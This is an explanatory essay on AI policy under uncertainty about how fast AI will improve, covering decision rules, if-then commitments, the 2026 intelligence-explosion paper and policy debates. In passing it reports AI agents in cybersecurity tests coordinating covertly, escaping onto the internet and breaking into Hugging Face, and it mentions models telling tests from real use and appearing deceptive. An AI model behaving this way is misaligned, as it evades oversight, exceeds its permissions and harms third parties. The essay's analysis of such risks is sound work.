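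Minimax regret ignores probabilities. This is useful if nobody trusts the estimates, but it can give strange results if one of the worlds is very unlikely. Suppose the damage in a fast world would be $1,000 billion and the only choices are to license now or do nothing. The maximum regret is $190 billion for doing nothing and $10 billion for licensing. The rule therefore selects licensing even if everyone agrees that the chance of a fast world is one in a million.

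### Precaution and Pascal's mugging

The precautionary principle can also remove the need to estimate a probability. In its strictest form, it forbids any activity that might endanger public health or safety until the people who want to do it prove that it is safe. Winter and Bullock object that this ignores the harm that a ban can do. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a disaster, but it might also prevent someone from discovering a treatment that would have saved millions of lives. The European Union uses a milder version that weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. This version is much easier to defend, but it again requires estimating those costs.

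Another version applies only to catastrophes such as human extinction. If the loss is infinite, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that restrictions in democracies might leave the research to authoritarian states. If extinction is possible whether or not a government restricts AI, calling the loss infinite does not help the government choose, and it still has to ask which policy makes extinction less likely.

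"Pascal's mugging" is philosophers' name for the worry that tiny probabilities of vast outcomes could justify anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised it in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue, also titled *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with something much more valuable. Pascal does not believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Eventually he claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance that this is true. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, and the wallet is worth about one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

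Nearly everyone thinks Pascal has made a mistake, but it is hard to say where. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests that some probabilities are too small to matter, but admits that any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that avoiding the mugger's conclusion creates other problems. Suppose someone with a guaranteed prize can repeatedly make it a thousand times more valuable by giving up 1% of their current chance of winning it. Each trade looks excellent. After 1,000 trades, however, they have only a one-in-23,000 chance of winning an unimaginably large prize, and further trades would make the chance as small as anyone liked. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse a thousandfold increase in the prize because of a tiny loss in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to keep accepting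 the trades and timid to refuse one.

A probability of several per cent can justify precautions even when the possible loss is not extreme. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave their rapid scenario for 2030 an average probability of 14%. Engineers routinely design flood defences for events with a 1% chance of happening in any year. The testing team in the earlier example was worth its cost at a probability of 10%, although the loss was only $100 billion, a sum that governments often deal with. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a million and refused to count any loss above $100 billion would still conclude that the team was worth its cost.

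The evidence also differs. Pascal has no more reason to expect a reward for handing over his wallet than a punishment. But METR's measurements at Anthropic gave people a reason to move their estimates in a particular direction, and later measurements could move them back.

But a precaution may have little chance of helping even if the chance of rapid progress is substantial. Suppose a campaigner claims that a donation of $1,000 would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, and that extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives. On those figures, the donation would save 10,000 lives on average, but almost the whole case for it depends on multiplying an enormous number by a tiny one that nobody can check. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential in much this way. It helps to check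 whether a measure would still seem worthwhile if its only benefit were preventing losses of an ordinary size.

### Acting too early and acting too late

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. According to the report, progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow down or stop, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically.

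The damage from acting too late is usually easier to see than the damage from a bad rule. If a dangerous model helps someone attack a hospital, investigators can trace the harm and the public can ask why nobody prevented it. The RAND review points out that nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued because of a bad rule. Compliance costs also tend to favour large companies over start-ups, and strict rules could prevent defenders from using AI against cyberattacks.

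Many past rules were premature or badly designed. Personal computers soon made a 1992 US law on home audio recording largely obsolete. Winter and Bullock also blame excessive regulation for making nuclear power too expensive, and think the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and government decisions eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

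The timing of rapid progress matters even if fears about it turn out to be correct. Suppose licences would prevent $20 billion of damage but cost the economy $10 billion a year. If a government introduces them five years before rapid progress arrives, they will have cost $50 billion by then. Disagreement over whether rapid progress will arrive in 2029 or 2040 can therefore matter a lot for an expensive restriction, even if everyone agrees that it will arrive. It matters much less for a measure with a small, one-off cost.

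Acting too late can also do serious harm. Winter and Bullock note that institutions often fail to take exponential growth seriously, and that governments need years to hire experts and set up secure testing. A government that suddenly realises it is unprepared may introduce harsher and clumsier rules than it would have chosen earlier. Attackers had a temporary advantage on the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan, who usually oppose drastic intervention, accept that earlier government action on cybersecurity might have reduced the harm.

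Some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A government can repeal a law, though this often takes years because companies and officials adapt to it. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, nobody can reliably withdraw them. This is a reason to act earlier on irreversible decisions, but it does not show that every AI company needs a licence.

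### Commitments triggered by capabilities

One way to avoid arguing about dates is to decide in advance what to do if AI develops a particular capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A company or regulator commits to having certain protections in place if a model has that capability, and to delaying the model if the protections are not ready.

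In his main example, the trigger is a model that can guide a determined person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model gave such people a better than 10% chance of success, for instance, the company could offer it only in ways that reliably prevented them from getting this help. It would also have to protect the model's weights from terrorists. If it could do neither, it should not even store the model.

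Karnofsky thinks this could appeal to people with very different forecasts. Someone who expects the capability soon also expects the protections soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects the company to do little more than run tests. This is similar to the example where the government prepares first and introduces licences only if it needs them.

A plan to add protections once a model reaches a trigger depends on noticing the trigger in time. The most informative test would be to ask novices to build a weapon with the model's help, but that would be unacceptable. Companies mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. Failing an easy test suggests that a model is still far from the trigger, but passing one does not show that it is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests adding protections before the model clearly reaches the trigger. Several companies did something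 similar in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

People can also disagree about whether a model has reached a trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that AI has now done this, or come close, and that companies should therefore pause. A critic could reply that the imagined trigger was too vague, since a model can behave deceptively in an experiment without being dangerous. A company could also exploit a vague trigger. Suppose a policy requires extra protections once AI doubles the pace of a company's research, but does not say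 how to measure the pace. If test scores were rising twice as fast as before but the company was finishing projects no faster, it could choose whichever measure suited it.

Competition is a more serious difficulty, because a company that keeps its commitment may fall behind one that made none. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for this situation, and warned that voluntary promises would not be enough in the long run without regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes if-then commitments as the principle behind the company's original 2023 policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 revision abandoned many of the earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that following such a rule while others raced ahead would not make the world safer.

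Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, supported the change and now prefers ambitious goals to specific promises. In his essay on the revision, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that one aim of the early policies was to make companies work urgently on protections. For that purpose, the promises did not have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking them would be embarrassing. This is a reasonable defence of the promises as a management tool, but it is much less reassuring to someone who expected a trigger to stop a dangerous model, because a company that can rewrite its promise can do so just when the promise becomes hard to keep.

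### Resilience whatever happens

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society better at withstanding harm from any source. Many of their proposals would be useful even if AI progressed slowly, and they call these "no regret" policies. Examples include early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government.

The threshold rule needs a small change to cover them. If a measure brings a benefit B in every future, it is worth taking when:

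p > (C − B) / (e × L)

If the testing team also prevents $600 million in losses from ordinary fraud and accidents, its threshold falls from 5% to 2%. If it prevents $1 billion in such losses, it pays for itself even if nobody ever automates AI research.

For example, an attacker trying to make a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, even with good advice from an AI. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would also help against an attacker who never used AI. By contrast, they think restricting access to advanced AI would delay its spread by a few months at most, because freely available models are so close behind the best ones.

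The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, thinks that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that its makers did not expect. If so, society might not know which defences to build. Resilience would also help little in a scenario like the darker ending of *AI 2027*, where AI can outwit every human institution. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate for a long time, while a restriction on a few companies is easier to announce.

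Not all of their proposals would be good choices in every scenario. They favour releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download, because this spreads power and helps defenders, but they admit that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies would have the opposite effects, so they doubt that a compromise would work. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now while preparing to change course, but a government that later changed course could not recall the models that companies had already released.

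### Preparing for several futures

The RAND review combines parts of these approaches. Large language models drafted most of its text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. It advises governments to treat forecasts as descriptions of futures they should be ready for, as military planners do with a war over Taiwan, and to start with investments that would be useful in any of them. It then recommends acting on different kinds of evidence in different areas:

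- Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, before companies release it. Here the review advises governments to assume that AI will progress at the faster end of the plausible range, because unnecessary testing facilities would cost far less than being unprepared for a dangerous capability.
- Support for research and training should continue steadily, because these take years to pay off and stopping and restarting them is expensive.
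- Help for workers can respond to actual job losses and wage changes, but governments need to set up the unemployment insurance and retraining schemes beforehand.

The review is more cautious than Karnofsky about automatic triggers. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The review would use such milestones as reasons to reconsider a plan, without deciding the response in advance. For example, governments should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress if AI could complete several-week software projects by itself or did more than half of AI research.

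Flexibility lets officials respond to circumstances that nobody predicted, but it also makes it easier for them to do nothing. Someone who expects rapid progress might accept it only if the government also set a review date and had to publish its reasons.

Even good preparations could come too late. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2029, and the review accepts that many of its proposals might not be ready by then. A retraining scheme that takes five years to legislate and build would not help workers who lost their jobs in the third year. The review therefore recommends starting immediately and prioritizing measures that governments can put in place quickly.

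## How the disagreement shapes policy debate

Governments had to choose among such measures during 2026 while the experts advising them still disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Part of the public argument was about that question, and much of the rest was about what would be lost in a slowdown, whether other countries would slow down too, and which companies would gain from new rules. People who share a forecast can still disagree about all of these.

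### The September 2026 paper

The most prominent case for preparing, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 28 September. It argues that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that the authors contributed in a personal capacity. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper, and Anthropic did not reply.

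Some of its evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic reported in a September post that the share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company noted that it had used its own models to rate the work. Chan and colleagues also mention evidence on the other side, such as GPT-6's failure on some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days.

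Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, assuming METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every three months. But METR's tasks in early 2026 took people no more than 30 hours, so the extrapolation goes far beyond the data.

The paper's estimate of the automated workforce is also very rough. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. All these figures assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

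Chan and colleagues calculate that a year of progress at today's pace might one day take about five weeks. They assume that AI does all AI research and use the growth model described earlier, in which progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress ends up more than ten times as fast.

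If β were 1.5, the result would reverse. The same nine doublings would take about four and a half years, and progress would slow to roughly half its original pace. The estimates do not rule this out, because the 90% intervals for two of the three research areas extend well into the range where progress slows. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

Chan and colleagues are open about most of this. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and say they lack direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They give no overall probability of an intelligence explosion. In May, Clark (2026) had made a narrower estimate in *Import AI 455*, putting the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. His co-authors may have very different estimates, and a reader who sees only "could"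 can't tell what probability is meant, just as the State Department official couldn't when he read Sherman Kent's "serious possibility".

The paper gives no probability, so its case for action depends on how much is at stake. Besides the general problem of speed, Chan and colleagues worry that people would lose the chance and the skill to notice problems in AI research. They cite an incident in which OpenAI agents assigned to separate cybersecurity tests coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also worry that a company or state with a modest lead could turn it into overwhelming power.

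Their first group of proposals would let governments see what happens inside the companies. Companies would report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their software improves, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would help estimate the returns to research, which the two sides dispute. Governments could also place auditors inside the companies, much as the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants.

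The second group would give governments ways to control the pace, such as setting safety conditions for continuing development, preparing to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and developing tools to check that other countries are keeping an agreement. The paper lists a limit on how much capabilities may grow in a given period as one option to consider. A summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also titled *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, describes this as "a speed limit on capabilities growth".

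The third group would help society adapt. It includes emergency plans for a loss of control or mass unemployment, better medical defences against biological attacks, and AI tools that help citizens challenge unlawful uses of AI by the state. Few sceptics would object to most of these, but the second group is much more controversial.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's call

Two months earlier, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies had published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Willison later put the total at 1,324.

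The letter's signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They also wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for ways to coordinate in future, not for a change of pace now. Someone who puts the chance of rapid progress at only 10% could reasonably sign such a letter, because developing the means to slow progress would sacrifice much less than actually slowing it.

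The signatories wanted government help partly because no company wanted to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 6 if both slow down and at 4 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 8. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint slowdown to a race.

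The numbers depend partly on what the companies believe about the danger. If both thought winning a race was so risky that it was worth only 5, each would prefer to slow down if it could be sure the other would too. They would then need a reliable way to check on each other more than they would need punishments. So tools for verifying a slowdown are most useful to companies that already take the danger seriously, and a company that does not would also have to be bound by a rule.

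Amodei's proposals grew more demanding during the year. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as saying that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. By September, he was calling for slower AI progress in "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that the essay proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

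### What the opponents object to

Some critics think the danger is unlikely. Yann LeCun, often listed with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather of AI", took no part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. His absence is weak evidence of his views, but he expects gradual progress, so his disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is largely about how likely the danger is, and evidence of a sustained acceleration should narrow it.

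President Trump objected instead to international control. Infocom reports that he said in a speech to the United Nations that the United States would completely reject any globalist plan to control AI. A person could hold this objection whether they expected an intelligence explosion next year or never, so better forecasts would not answer it. An agreement that left enforcement to national governments might do more to address it.

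Competition with China is a separate difficulty. A law that made every American company slow down would recreate the dilemma between countries, because a Chinese company might use the time to catch up. Believing that rapid progress is likely can make people more worried about this. Someone who expects the first country with automated research to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to want her own country to get there first, and an equally clear reason to want an agreement that both countries can verify. Which she favours depends on whether she thinks verification can work and how dangerous she thinks the resulting AI would be.

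Some people also suspect that a limit on the pace of AI development could protect the companies that are already ahead. Smaller companies would find the costs of audits and paperwork harder to bear. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay, which presented powerful AI as a threat, "also reads as a positioning statement". Chan and colleagues recognise that a government could also use badly designed rules to slow down every company except one it favours.

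The suspicion is reasonable, but the signatories have interests on both sides. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, and their companies compete fiercely with one another. A motive also doesn't show whether the claim is true, but it is a reason to rely less on what the companies say and more on outside measurements, which the signatories' opponents could support too.

### Where people with different forecasts agree

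At the CSET workshop in July 2025, Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini tried for two days to find a strong disagreement about the next few years and were surprised when they couldn't. Carlini then brought the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams together to write the joint article that Asterisk published that November.

They all thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look much as it does today. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so they only narrowly agreed that it would not arrive before 2029.

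This part of the agreement has since weakened. By the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was early 2029 or sooner. In November, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

The policies they agreed on depend much less on dates. Both teams wanted independent auditors to examine leading AI systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that AI should not yet control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human intentions, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They generally welcomed the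 spread of AI through the economy, which helps people benefit from it and learn about its risks.

The most important conclusion Narayanan and Kapoor shared with the *AI 2027* authors was that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, but they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did start to improve itself, so they would want to know quickly if that happened. The *AI 2027* authors would want to know because they expect AI to start improving itself.

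A larger group at the CSET workshop had come to a similar view. Participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparation should start now. They were most interested in transparency. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could give the government detailed information in private and publish a more general version. Whistleblower laws could also cover more than illegal conduct, since an employee might see something alarming but legal.

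Even on transparency, participants disagreed about whether the law should require it. Some with government experience said that AI companies already shared information willingly in informal conversations. A legal duty might lead companies to let their lawyers decide what to share, and it could require outdated measurements for years. But a company that shares voluntarily can stop when the information becomes embarrassing. Toner and colleagues recommend neither approach, though they note that the US government might be able to demand the information under an existing law, the Defense Production Act.

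Think tanks have also looked for measures that don't require agreement on a forecast. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes 23 "low-regret" ideas from IFP for dealing with automated AI research. RAND proposed that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, which Clark calls a "Freedom of Action" strategy in *Import AI 473*. These proposals are like paying to draft a licensing law before deciding whether to use it.

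### Where agreement ends

The consensus is weaker for measures that would stop a company from doing something it wants to do. A limit on the pace of progress would sacrifice a great deal if rapid progress were never going to happen, so under the threshold rule, rapid progress must be much more probable to justify a limit than to justify an audit. A limit is also hard to define. Suppose a law had forbidden companies from improving their models more than 1.5 times as fast as in 2025. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in November was 1.9, which is over the limit, but another way of analysing the scores gave 1.1. A regulator could have prosecuted Anthropic based on the first estimate, and Anthropic could have cited the second in its defence.

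Thresholds that decide which companies a law covers are also disputed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) gives the example of a US executive order under President Biden that applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some researchers support such thresholds because computing power is easy to measure. Others think it is a poor guide to risk, or would use it only alongside measures of a model's capabilities or number of users. Better software makes computing power an even less reliable guide. If training became three times as efficient each year, a company could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold.

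The two sides also disagree about whether restrictions would achieve anything. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt it because freely available models follow closely behind the best ones, but Toner and colleagues suggest that this might change. If AI research accelerated inside a few companies and they kept their best models private, the gap could widen and policies that assume a small gap could fail. This gives both sides another reason to want data on the models that companies use internally. But that data would not settle what a government should do if the gap grows. Kapoor and Narayanan could see a wider gap as a dangerous concentration of power and want more open models, while someone worried about loss of control could want fewer.

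International controls face the most opposition. Chan and colleagues want countries to negotiate agreements against destabilising uses of advanced AI and to fund research into how to check compliance. They also want governments to clarify whether and how they would deter another country from greatly expanding its automated research. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States could use controls on computing hardware to slow its competitors, and gather intelligence on foreign companies that do not share information. A country that followed only Toner and colleagues' suggestions might find it harder to win a rival's trust for the agreements that Chan and colleagues propose.

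### What governments have adopted

Most measures that governments have adopted are close to what both sides accept, and many are weaker. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with transparency or safety at AI companies. But according to Chan and colleagues, such rules either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify what the company must report. Toner and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act may not apply to models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. Since most of the leading companies are American, the Act could miss much of the relevant activity. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the Act and a US national security memorandum both identify self-improving AI as a concern in general terms.

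On 29 September 2026, the day after the paper was published, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord includes a form of auditing, which both author teams had supported, but a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and no legal penalty.

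The US government has also shown that it can act forcefully. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These decisions affected who could use particular models but set no general limit on how fast companies may improve AI, and a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it.

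The table compares these measures with what each side has asked for.

| Type of measure | Chan and colleagues | Kapoor and Narayanan | Adopted by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Standard data on how far AI automates AI research | Openness about safety measures, incidents and capability trends | State laws and an EU code that say little about automated research |
| Outside checks | Auditors inside the leading companies, possibly by law | Regular independent audits | Voluntary promises |
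| Control of the pace | Tools to slow or pause automated research, and perhaps a limit | Better defences in society instead of restrictions | Restrictions on a few releases |

METR's review of Anthropic in November showed that a voluntary check can produce the kind of information both sides wanted. But Anthropic decided what METR could publish, and it had written the threshold that it later said its research had met. Chan and colleagues propose that a government choose the indicators and require every leading company to report them. People who expect slow progress might still support this, because several years of unremarkable figures would be the best evidence for their view.

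### When a scenario becomes a headline

Much of the public hears about these arguments through headlines, which often leave out the conditions. Chan and colleagues write that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". Stan (2026) used only the second half as her headline, *The window for action may close*, which makes a statement about one possible future sound like a warning about the present.

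A Chinese press report, 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, put the five-week figure in its headline. The article explains that the figure assumes full automation and continued high returns to research, but the headline leaves out both conditions. Either could be false. Someone who gave full automation by 2030 a 40% chance, and high enough returns a 50% chance if automation happened, would give a pace like that at most a 20% chance.

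Similarly, CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the employees' letter urged the government to slow down AI development, although the letter asked for the tools to do so. Readers who opposed a slowdown could then reject the letter without considering what it proposed.

Forecasters share the responsibility with journalists. The AI Futures Project's November title is ambiguous in the same way as the title *AI 2027*, since "will happen in 2027" could describe a most likely year, a median or something close to certainty. When a scenario's date passes without incident, critics can treat the whole idea as refuted. Writers could reduce the problem by stating the probability, or at least the main condition, in the same sentence as the prediction.

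### When disagreement becomes an excuse

A politician can make the opposite mistake by saying that the government should wait until the experts agree. Waiting is also a decision, and it makes sense only if rapid progress is unlikely enough or the available measures are bad enough.

A legislator might vote against a low-cost reporting law because nobody knows which experts are right about AI progress. Yet under the threshold rule, even the most sceptical expert's estimate might be high enough to justify the law.

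Disagreement can also be a reason to act, if the action would produce evidence. Nobody knows how much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research, partly because only AI companies have the data. Requiring them to share it could help resolve the disagreement, so legislators who wait for experts to agree first may wait a long time.

The argument for waiting is stronger when a measure is expensive and hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the experts' disagreement as a reason not to restrict AI, but they also support audits, whistleblower protection and stronger public defences. Supporters of drastic action can also misuse uncertainty. Nobody can rule out an intelligence explosion, but that does not show that a particular law would prevent one, or that its benefits would exceed its costs.

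### Could scientists reach a consensus?

Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should help scientists agree on questions that matter for policy. The International AI Safety Report already summarises the evidence, but he argues that no established body tries to form a consensus from it. NeurIPS could start with a permanent working group, a category for papers on policy, and debates with surveys of researchers' opinions before and after the conference.

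His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, who meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. When they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms with fixed probabilities, as Kent had wanted the CIA to do. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the evidence.

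Some researchers would say a scientific conference should stay out of politics. Bommasani answers that NeurIPS already publishes work on AI policy, and that he would begin with technical questions, such as which tests of AI are trustworthy. Others would say AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists once disagreed strongly too, and that people with different forecasts can still agree on what to measure. The joint article by the two teams supports him on this point. However, climate scientists had decades to reach agreement, and AI researchers may have only a few years if the fast-progress view is right. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has an interest in the result. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest could deal with this.

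The more serious objection, which Bommasani acknowledges, is that a search for consensus can hide extreme possibilities. Critics of the IPCC have argued that its reports concentrate on expected outcomes, because scientists agree on those more easily, and play down less likely but much worse ones. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks. Suppose 80 members of a panel of 100 give an intelligence explosion a 2% chance and the other 20 give it 60%. If the panel reported only the majority's view, it would call an explosion very unlikely, and a government might reject a precaution that was justified at any probability above 5%, even though the panel's average is nearly 14%. If the panel published all 100 estimates with the reasons for them, the government could see that a fifth of the panel held a very different view and ask them why.
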